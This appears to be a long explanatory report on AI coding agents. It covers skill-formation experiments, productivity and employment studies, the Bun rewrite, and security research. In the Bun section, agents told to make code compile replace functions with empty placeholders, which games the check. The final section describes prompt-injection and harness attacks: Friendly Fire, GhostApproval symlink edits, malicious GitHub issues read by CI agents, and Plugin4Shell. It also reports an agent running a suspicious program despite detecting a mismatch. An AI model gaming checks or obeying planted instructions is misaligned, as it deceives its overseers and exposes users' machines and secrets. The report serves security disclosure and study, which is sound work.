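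The developers had 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. All of them could read instructions and search the web, but only a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-4o in a chat window, had access to their code and could write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew about the quiz in advance, but Shen and Tamkin had told them to work as fast as possible.

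The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the control group 67 per cent, according to Anthropic. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant. The AI group trailed most on questions about debugging, a skill people need when they review an agent's code. The median developer in the control group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think solving those errors helped the control group learn.

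Results within the AI group varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns of use.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
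| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The people who asked for explanations or concepts did about as well as the control group or better. They chose this approach themselves, so the result does not prove that it protected their learning. Someone who already half understands a library may ask better questions and also score higher on the quiz. The groups are also tiny, and the one with the highest average had only two people.

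### Understanding code that an agent wrote

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to agent use in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They had 54 computer science students program a variant of tic-tac-toe as a website. Half the students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they still had to write most of the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

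Students who used the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did considerably worse on 12 questions about their own code. These asked them, for example, to recognise its functions or predict the effect of a change. In the last part, everyone had 20 minutes to add features with only the limited chatbot. The students who had used the agent did slightly better, but only because they started with more complete code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had written the code themselves did better.

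Students with more web programming knowledge produced better first versions with the chatbot, but nearly everyone did well with the agent. In both groups, students who knew more still tended to understand the result better. A teacher or manager who sees only the finished code could therefore miss that its author cannot explain it.

Students could review the agent's changes file by file, accept them all at once, or send the next prompt, which accepted them automatically. Those who accepted changes automatically averaged 62 per cent on the questions about their code, compared with 78 per cent for those who reviewed each file. These groups had only six and seven students respectively, and those who reviewed each file knew more about web programming from the start. They still understood their code less well than the average student with the chatbot.

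This trial compares an agent with a restricted chatbot, not with working without AI. Balepur and colleagues chose the chatbot partly because participants often break a ban on AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the group without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did so in the next pilot despite explicit warnings, so the researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Such cheating would make the two groups more alike and hide a real effect.

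### How far the results apply to background agents

Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because using an agent requires less thought about the problem than typing questions into a chat. The low scores of participants who had the assistant write all the code suggest the same, as do the results of Balepur and colleagues. But the students in the agent trial sent almost six prompts on average within 50 minutes and could watch their website take shape. Neither experiment tested background agents, whose users may see nothing until the pull request arrives.

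The comparison with manual work also changes when an agent runs in the background, because the developer can do something else in the meantime. In the experiments, each developer had only one task to learn from. A developer who delegates a routine library update may spend the next hour on a harder problem and learn more from that, or may spend it starting more agents. A loss of learning is easier to predict when the developer needed to learn from the delegated task, as beginners often do.

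Both experiments tested people within about two hours, but programming skill develops over years. The longer-term evidence is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI-style practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite international contests. The contests may select people who use AI without letting it replace their practice. People who were already losing interest may also have relied on AI more, so this pattern cannot show that AI caused the slower improvement.

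In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse after the researchers removed it, but they chose whether to ask, so it is again unclear whether the help caused the difference. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that controlled studies repeatedly show better immediate results with AI and flat or lower ability without it, but concludes that this does not prove a loss of skill across the workforce. A direct test for background agents would randomly assign developers to use them or not for several months, then have everyone debug unfamiliar code alone. This would require developers willing to give up their agents for that long, and METR has already had difficulty finding developers willing to do so for individual tasks.

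## Company records and employment data

A company's own records cover the ordinary work of all its developers for months or years, including the tasks that METR's participants withheld. But who uses AI, and when, isn't random, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it, and their estimates depend heavily on whom they compare. Research on employment has the same problem.

### One company's attempt to double its output

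In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The developers first used Cursor and later mostly Claude Code, with no spending cap.

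The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise may have had causes other than AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. This gave a more cautious estimate that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer adopted AI, and the rest of the gain came as the developer used it more.

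The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Productive developers generate more AI-written code, so heavy use may partly be a result of high output. Two other statistical methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, neither of them significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

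There is little sign that developers split their work into smaller pieces, although a target like this also gives them a reason to do so. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in output. Developers submitted 2.1 times as many new features and 2.6 times as many bug fixes, but the records do not show whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. Larger pull requests may not mean more useful work either, since METR's maintainers often complained that agents' code was wordy.

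Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, an estimate not distinguishable from zero. This fits METR's first trial, which found a slowdown in large, old codebases. The researchers regard their result as an upper bound for the industry, because the company had many new repositories and strongly encouraged AI use. The company's spending on Claude Code rose from 42 dollars per developer in July 2025 to 856 dollars in April 2026, or roughly 19 dollars per pull request.

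### Who reviews the extra code

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review. The company coped mainly by having AI bots review the code.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
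| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Judging by comments alone, human reviews therefore became less thorough on average. Towards the end of the period, the company also began to let AI approve some changes without a human reviewer.

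After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month. They did not go through more rounds of revision. The most likely reason for the delay is that reviewers had too much to do, though AI may also have worked on more complicated changes.

He and colleagues looked for signs that thinner review had let more faults through and found none. Reverts did not rise as a share of pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are reassuring about sudden failures, but they provide little evidence about whether code that works today will be hard to change in two years.

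Open-source projects show a milder version of the same problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed review in the public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8 points lower. The gap disappears in figures weighted by contributor, so a few very active people probably account for it. The contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" already worked with less review than others in early 2024, before agents were in use. Their review rate was about 50 per cent then and later fell below 30 per cent.

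### From more code to more software

Pull requests are an intermediate product, so *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces the effects of AI from lines of code to finished releases. The study uses public GitHub data and Microsoft's usage records for more than 100,000 developers. It separates three kinds of tool: autocomplete, interactive agents that work alongside the developer, and background agents such as the cloud version of Codex.

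People who don't appear to use AI today may be using it privately, so they make a poor comparison group. Demirer and colleagues instead matched each adopter with a developer from the same week one year earlier. Both had to be active on the matching date and have similar records over the previous 12 weeks. This reduces the risk of mistaking a busy period for an effect of the tool, but someone may still try a new agent because a big project is about to begin.

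The estimated effect becomes smaller at each stage of production:

| Output per developer | After adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Most of the 180 per cent rise in commits comes from the two older kinds of tool, autocomplete and interactive agents, which together account for a rise of 140 per cent. Background agents lift the total from 2.4 to 2.8 times the starting level, an increase of about a sixth.

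The 30 per cent gain in releases does not include any effect of background agents. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, a summary published by the MIT Sloan School of Management, that the researchers did not calculate one because these agents cannot release software directly. The figure comes from compounding gains of about 10 per cent from autocomplete and 20 per cent from interactive agents. The study leaves open whether background agents lead to more releases by freeing their users' time.

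Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. How much extra code helps depends on whether it can replace that effort, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. A value of zero means that code and effort are useful only in fixed proportions, and a high value means that one can easily replace the other. The estimate here is 0.25, which is low. For a single stage in which both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight (a simplification for illustration), the model becomes

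*Y* = (½ × *X*<sup>−3</sup> + ½ × *H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

where *Y* is output, *X* the amount of code and *H* the human effort that goes into reviewing, testing and releasing it. If *X* doubles and *H* stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. If *X* grows without limit, output rises by only 26 per cent. At that point nearly all further progress has to come from *H*, either because people put in more effort or because AI takes over some of it.

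At He and colleagues' company, AI took over much of the reviewing, which may be one reason why the number of merged pull requests kept pace with the amount of code written. Testing is harder to hand over to AI when nobody has written down what the software should do. An agent can produce a working booking page in an afternoon, but somebody still has to try it with real customers to find out what they need, such as the option to pay by bank transfer.

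Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for open-source programs. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, moderately in Google's and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, has not risen in any of the four. A larger share of new apps never reaches even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or good ones may need longer to find users, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

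The number of releases is also a rough measure of output. A team that publishes monthly updates may keep to that schedule but put more into each one, so counting releases would understate the gain. The study also leaves out most software that companies sell to other businesses or write for their own use, such as an accounting tool that may be useful but will never appear in an app store.

### An easy case for agents: moving Bun to Rust

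A project can avoid much of the review bottleneck if it already has good tests. Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, has over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude Code to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused Bun's crashes. The agents took 11 days, and Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that a small team would have needed a full year.

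Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 instances of Claude working at once. One instance translated a file, and two others reviewed the change without access to the first one's reasoning. The reviewers were told to assume the code was wrong and find out how. A fourth instance then applied the corrections. Sumner tried this on three files before he started on all 1,448.

Several features of the task suited the agents. The old code defined what the new code had to do, so nobody had to work out the requirements. Bun's tests contain about a million checks and are written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. The work was easy to divide by file, and once the agents had translated everything, the compiler listed about 16,000 errors that Sumner could divide among the agents. He also knew the project better than anyone. He spent three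 hours working out translation rules with Claude, and for most of the 11 days he read the agents' output and adjusted their instructions.

He had to intervene more than once. The agents shared working folders and started undoing each other's changes. When he told them to get the code to compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders. He added a rule telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Without this supervision, the program would have compiled but done very little.

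The translated version passed its tests on all six supported platforms on 14 May. In July Willison found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, so Anthropic had put the new version into everyday use by then. Sumner works at Anthropic, which has owned Bun since December 2025, so he had an interest in the outcome. He also had better tools than most developers, because he used a model that was not yet public.

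The Rust rewrite took eleven days instead of a year, which is more than thirty times faster, but it did not save Bun a year of engineering. Sumner considered a year-long rewrite unrealistic and had planned to reduce the errors with stricter coding rules instead. The gain for Bun's users is the difference between the Rust version and a more carefully written Zig version, which may be large. METR's distinction between speed and value applies here too. Most projects also lack Bun's advantages, because a new feature has no earlier version to copy and no existing tests.

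### Why the share of AI-written code is a poor measure

Anthropic, Google and other AI companies publicise the share of their new code that AI writes. These figures do not show how much code people would have written without AI, or whether the additional code was worth having.

The company in He and colleagues' study illustrates the first problem. By April 2026 it labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-written, but its output had only doubled. If people had kept writing as many pull requests as before, a 90 per cent AI share would have meant ten times the output. In early 2025 the average developer opened 21 pull requests a month, nearly all written by people. In April 2026 the average was 44, of which about 40 were AI-written and four were not. Roughly 17 of the 40 AI-written pull requests therefore replaced human work, and 23 were additional.

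AI could write 100 per cent of a company's code without the company producing any more software than before, if its developers used the time they once spent typing to check the code. The share also depends on how a company defines AI-written code. The definition can include a change that a person designed in detail and an agent typed, as well as one that an agent made on its own overnight. Shares from different companies are comparable only if the companies use the same definition, and even a rising share within one company is mainly evidence of how widely its staff use the tools.

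### Young workers in exposed occupations

If each developer can produce more, employers may need fewer of them. But software may also become so much cheaper that customers order more of it, and employers may then need as many developers as before, or more. Either outcome is possible in theory, so economists have turned to employment records.

The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), which uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. The August 2026 version covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026, at firms that were ADP customers throughout. The researchers used ratings made with GPT-4 to rank occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models. They then split the occupations into five groups and tracked employment in each from November 2022, when OpenAI released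 ChatGPT.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 per cent. In the three least exposed groups, employment at the same ages grew by about 10 per cent. The headline figure compares the two:

0.89 / 1.10 − 1 = −0.19

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was thus 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other group. That figure is not the share of them who lost their jobs. Total employment at these ages fell by about 2 per cent, and among older workers, employment in the exposed and less exposed groups did not diverge in the same way. The records show no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

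Employers hired fewer young workers into jobs exposed to AI, while those already in such jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. A drop in hiring may be less visible than layoffs, but it matters to anyone looking for a first job.

The strongest hint that AI played a part comes from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where users tend to hand whole tasks to the model, and did not fall consistently in those where they mostly use it for help. Rising interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused.

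The researchers' own checks give reasons for caution. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 18 to 9 percentage points. In a larger sample of firms, the gap shrinks from 19 to 6 points and is no longer statistically significant. The adjustment is right if the pandemic damaged graduates' education or job market for reasons unrelated to AI, but it removes part of the effect being measured if AI is especially good at what people learn at university. The true effect may lie anywhere between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates.

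The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap was not distinguishable from zero. The ADP customers in the sample are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. The national comparison ends in 2024, so it cannot confirm or refute the later widening.

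### Remote work and other explanations

Remote work also spread shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Lambert and Schindler argue in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that it explains much of what others have blamed on AI. Managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners remotely, which makes experienced people relatively more attractive to hire. The two explanations are hard to separate because they concern largely the same jobs. Across occupations, exposure to remote work and exposure to AI have a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical ranking.

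Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. Considered separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer junior people. By 2025, the junior share of new hires for financial analyst jobs had fallen by about five percentage points relative to the share for construction carpenters.

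The timing partly supports them. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a newsletter article, points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* adds that recent graduates had been losing ground to other workers for years and that only 3.7 per cent of American firms reported using AI in September 2023. AI could still have contributed later. In the ADP data, employment in exposed occupations had lost its pandemic gains by November 2022 and then kept falling for more than three years.

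Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation on their own records. Adjusting for Lambert and Schindler's measure reduced the gap only from 18 to 15 points. They found the same pattern in jobs that people can hardly do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They also copied the other study's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a decline. The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from the data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count jobs on payrolls and define junior workers by age, while the other study uses online CVs and job advertisements and defines them by role and experience.

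Research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests that firms that adopted remote work may also have been quicker to adopt generative AI. If so, a measure of remote work could pick up some of AI's effect, because it would be a better indicator of which firms actually use AI than a rating of occupations is. Lambert and Schindler checked whether random errors in the AI rating could explain their result and concluded that the errors would have to be implausibly large, but that check does not cover this error, which would not be random. Neither study can show how much of the decline is due to AI, and Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects on the labour market.

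Comparisons of other outcomes are just as mixed. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, notes in *Class of 2026* that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed jobs, and concludes that AI is probably not the main cause. That conclusion is reasonable for the labour market as a whole, but a general slowdown could hide a separate effect on a few occupations.

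Data on firms that buy AI show almost the opposite. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs of more than 21,000 American firms. At those that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level employees grew by 12 per cent in the two years after adoption. This does not prove that AI creates junior jobs, because these may be successful firms that can afford both software and staff. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms stop hiring beginners after buying AI.

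### Software developers, and agents in particular

Most of these figures cover every exposed occupation, including customer service and bookkeeping as well as programming. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out all computer occupations, their estimate for young workers hardly changes, so the 19 per cent gap is not a good measure of how coding agents have affected programmers.

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), breaks down ADP's data on developers by age. Employment of young developers has fallen since late 2022, while that of older developers has stayed fairly stable or grown. Comparing more and less exposed jobs can separate the effects of AI from those of remote work only in occupations that rank high on one and low on the other. Software developers rank near the top on both, so the remote-work debate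 is least helpful for explaining their employment.

Entry-level jobs made up 38.6 per cent of postings on the job site ZipRecruiter in March 2026, down from 43.4 per cent three years earlier, according to figures quoted by Temple University. Conversable Economist's *The Job Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026) puts unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 27 at a little over 5 per cent, and describes this as a change but not an apocalypse. Neither figure is specific to software.

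The evidence linking the gap to background agents is weaker still. The gap was already 15 per cent in July 2025, two months after OpenAI released the cloud version of Codex, and the same calculation gives 19 per cent for June 2026. Most of the gap therefore opened before it became common to delegate whole tasks to background agents. Agents may have contributed to the later widening, but the payroll data do not record which firms used them. Demirer and colleagues distinguish agents from autocomplete, but they measure output, not jobs. A study that combined both kinds of data could follow hiring at firms before and after their developers began to delegate tasks to agents.

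### A shift towards specifying and reviewing

Employment may also be moving between kinds of programming work. IntuitionLabs (2026), a technology company, cites figures from the magazine IEEE Spectrum showing that the number of programmers fell by 27.5 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while the number of software developers, whose work involves more design, fell by only 0.3 per cent. This fits the idea that writing code to someone else's specification is losing value. However, the figures are second-hand, and employers can produce the same pattern by changing people's job titles.

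The change in developers' daily work is clearer. The trade publication LeadDev argues in *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) that evaluating code has replaced writing it as the main skill. Sumner spent most of his 11 days on Bun evaluating code. In Anthropic's usage logs, too, people made most of the planning decisions and left most of the execution to Claude. At the company He and colleagues studied, managers gained the most, about 86 per cent, perhaps because delegating to an agent let people who had written little code contribute again.

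But people whose job is to review do not necessarily review carefully. Developers at that company approved a growing number of changes without comment, so if review is now the central skill, they were practising it less on each change.

This may matter most for beginners, who learn from what reviewers write. Research by Emanuel and colleagues, cited by Lambert and Schindler, found that engineers who sit near their colleagues receive 18.3 per cent more feedback on their code, and that the youngest benefit most. Remote work and large numbers of AI-written pull requests could therefore both harm junior developers by reducing the attention they get from senior ones. None of these studies tested that directly, but a company could start by counting, from its own records, the written comments its newest developers receive each month.

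## Security researchers' attacks on coding agents

Security researchers study what an attacker could make a coding agent do by writing some of the text it reads. The studies of speed and output don't account for such attackers. In 2026, security researchers published working attacks on most of the well-known coding agents, often using the vendors' default settings.

### Why the weakness is structural

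*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send information out. An agent that meets all three can read a hostile instruction, fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

Coding agents often have all three because their work requires them. An agent that sorted incoming bug reports for the stationer in the earlier example would read text written by strangers, could post replies in public, and might hold a key to the shop's servers. Most coding agents can also run commands, so an attacker can do damage without stealing anything, such as by deleting files or slipping a change into code that customers will install.

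Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database and runs as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model receives both in a single stream of tokens. Training can make a model less likely to obey instructions in a stranger's bug report, but nobody has found a way to guarantee that it won't.

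Vendors therefore usually respond to a reported attack by closing the route through which the data left. This works for a single product, but users who connect their own tools can recreate the dangerous combination. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which alone could read public issues, access private repositories and create pull requests that exposed the private data.

### Project files

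The simplest attacks use files in the repository the agent works on. In 2025 the security company Check Point reported that the command-line tool for OpenAI's Codex started programs listed in a project's configuration files without asking the user. Anyone who could add such a file to a shared repository could run code on a colleague's machine. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by the time Check Point published it.

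Configuration files are a fairly narrow target, and vendors can patch how their software handles them. Anthropic shipped three such patches in the six months before July 2026. That month the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, published an attack called Friendly Fire that needs no configuration file.

Its researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates. They added a malicious program and ordinary-looking documentation that presented it as part of a routine security check. They then asked an agent to test the project's security. Claude Code ran in auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex ran in auto-review with GPT-5.5, with otherwise standard settings. With all four models, the agent ran the program without asking the user, which would have let an attacker run any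 code on that machine. The researchers did not try to gain administrator rights or reach other computers.

Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs, Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match its supposed source code but ran it anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the project contained any prompt injections, both answered no.

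No patch existed when The Hacker News (2026) covered the attack, and there were no reports of anyone using it outside the laboratory. The researchers informed both companies, although the finding fell outside the companies' disclosure programmes. Neither company had answered a request for comment when ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* appeared. The attack works only when an agent can run commands, is in one of these automatic modes and is reviewing code its user does not control. In July users still had to switch auto mode on, but it has since become Claude Code's default, so many more people now use it.

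AI Now concludes that no agent should read untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, and that agents are unfit for defending critical infrastructure. Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, agrees with AI Now's diagnosis but rejects its conclusion. He blames setups where one process reads untrusted text, runs commands and has access to a sensitive environment, with a classifier as the only safeguard. The experiment supports his narrower claim better, because the malicious program ran directly on the host in the tested setup. AI Now argues that attackers could also break out of a sandbox, citing two flaws found in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026, but it did not test this.

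### The approval dialogue

Asking a person for approval before each change should stop an attack like Friendly Fire, provided the request describes the change accurately. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, describes six coding assistants whose requests were inaccurate or came too late.

Wiz, a cloud security company, used symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, to attack coding agents. A malicious repository can contain a link that looks like a project settings file but leads to a sensitive file on the developer's machine, such as the list of keys accepted for logging in. If the agent edits the supposed settings file, it changes the sensitive file instead, and the attacker may gain lasting access to the machine. Attackers have used symbolic links against other software for decades.

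| Tool | When the sensitive file changed | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Before the user saw an "Undo" button | Fixed in May |
| Windsurf | Before the "Accept" and "Reject" buttons appeared | Acknowledged, no fix reported |
| Augment | Without any dialogue | Acknowledged, no fix reported |
| Cursor | After the user approved an edit to the link | Fixed in June |
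| Google Antigravity | After the user approved an edit to the link | Fixed in May |
| Claude Code | After the user approved an edit to the link | Rejected the report |

The first three tools had no real approval step. The other three asked for permission but displayed the name of the link instead of the file it pointed to. Three vendors fixed the flaw 12 to 14 weeks after Wiz reported it, which Wiz describes as prompt.

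Anthropic's rejection started a dispute about who is responsible. The company told Wiz that the attack was outside its threat model, the set of dangers that a product's makers commit to defend against. Users must confirm that they trust a folder before starting Claude Code in it, and in Wiz's scenario the user also approved the edit. Anthropic argued that the user was responsible for the result because they had consented twice.

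Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information. In its tests, Claude had identified the file in its written reasoning as a link to a sensitive one, but the dialogue mentioned only an edit to `project_settings.json`. Even a developer who read the dialogue carefully could not have learned from it that the edit would affect the sensitive file.

Anthropic's position is reasonable for the first confirmation, since a tool cannot vet every folder for its user, but much weaker for the second. A dialogue about a single edit is only useful if the user may not want every edit in a trusted folder, so trusting the folder can't excuse a misleading dialogue. Showing the true destination also takes little work. Wiz sells software that detects this kind of attack, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but three competing vendors accepted the finding and changed their products.

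Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that, after an internal review, it had added such a warning in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, so the warning may not have covered the case Wiz tested. Wiz says versions from 2.1.173 onwards resolve the link and warn the user.

The argument from consent largely does not apply to background agents. According to Phoenix Security, a security vendor, Anthropic confirmed that Claude Code deliberately skips asking whether to trust the folder in non-interactive runs. Nobody is there to approve edits either. Whoever configures the run in effect consents in advance to whatever the repository contains, including files that someone adds later.

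### Public issues read by agents in CI

Agents in CI jobs run with this lack of supervision and read text that strangers can write. Elad Meged of Novee Security, a company that automates penetration testing, attacked the agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run on their own public repositories. He presented the full results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* points out that the vendors could not blame careless users, because he used each vendor's default configuration.

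Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) reports that the results differed by vendor. Meged found three flaws in Claude Code that let an attacker run code, read arbitrary files and steal keys and GitHub tokens. He found one flaw in Google's Gemini CLI, with the maximum severity score of 10.0. The harness did not enforce a restriction the operator had set, so an attacker could steal a GitHub token and possibly alter Gemini CLI's main repository. Altered code could then have reached every organisation that installs the tool.

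OpenAI used Codex to find duplicate issues. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* explains that an attacker could make the first agent leave behind an instruction file that a second agent trusted in a later run. Codex protected certain files from changes, but its check for which files to protect was faulty, so a single malicious issue could influence unrelated work.

Meged told Help Net Security (*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, 2026) that the flaws were in the harness and that prompt injection was only the means of delivering these attacks. For example, a harness may approve a command because it looks harmless, then publish the output because publishing is the default. Each decision is defensible, but together they can expose a secret on a public page. A vendor that tests each check separately would miss this.

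All three vendors fixed the reported flaws before Novee published them, but Meged doubts that single patches are enough. Anthropic fixed one flaw after another and paid him a bounty each time, but each fix changed what the harness treated as safe, and he could see from the change where to look next. By the last round he could extract secrets without contacting an outside server or leaving a log entry. He prefers the response from Google, which described its fix as an update to the "trust model" and so treated the flaw as a design problem.

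Novee found similar configurations in over 100 public repositories, probably a small share of those in use. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* counts more than 12,000 public workflows that use Claude Code's GitHub integration and over 1,000 that use Gemini CLI's, but doesn't measure how many of them are vulnerable. Private repositories are harder to survey, but the security firm Aikido says its tests found at least five Fortune 500 companies with this kind of exposure, according to The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab workflows create new enterprise security risks*.

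### Pinned plugins

In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw that defeated plugin "pinning" in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Pinning is meant to keep a plugin from changing after someone has reviewed it. The agent records the exact version that passed the review and installs only that one.

All four agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not check that they had received it, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the pin appeared intact. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so malicious code could reach people who had installed the plugin months earlier and done nothing since. The code would run with the same access to company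 systems as the employee using the agent.

The version of the attack that affects Claude Code, Codex and Copilot does not work when the plugin's code is stored on GitHub, whose naming rules happen to prevent it, but it works on Bitbucket and on servers that organisations run themselves. The attacker also has to control a plugin that people already use. AIR argues that this is realistic, because a plugin it had built for earlier research spread to more than 26,000 agents before it was removed. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it says were not affected, so it benefits from alarm about the alternatives.

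Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published. Google had decided to retire Gemini CLI instead of fixing it and advised users to move to Antigravity, so every remaining Gemini CLI installation is exposed.

Plugins are also becoming easier to share between agents. Vaughan (2026), in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Vercel and the company behind Cursor published a common plugin format on 6 August 2026. This saves developers work, but it could also let one malicious plugin run on several agents without changes.

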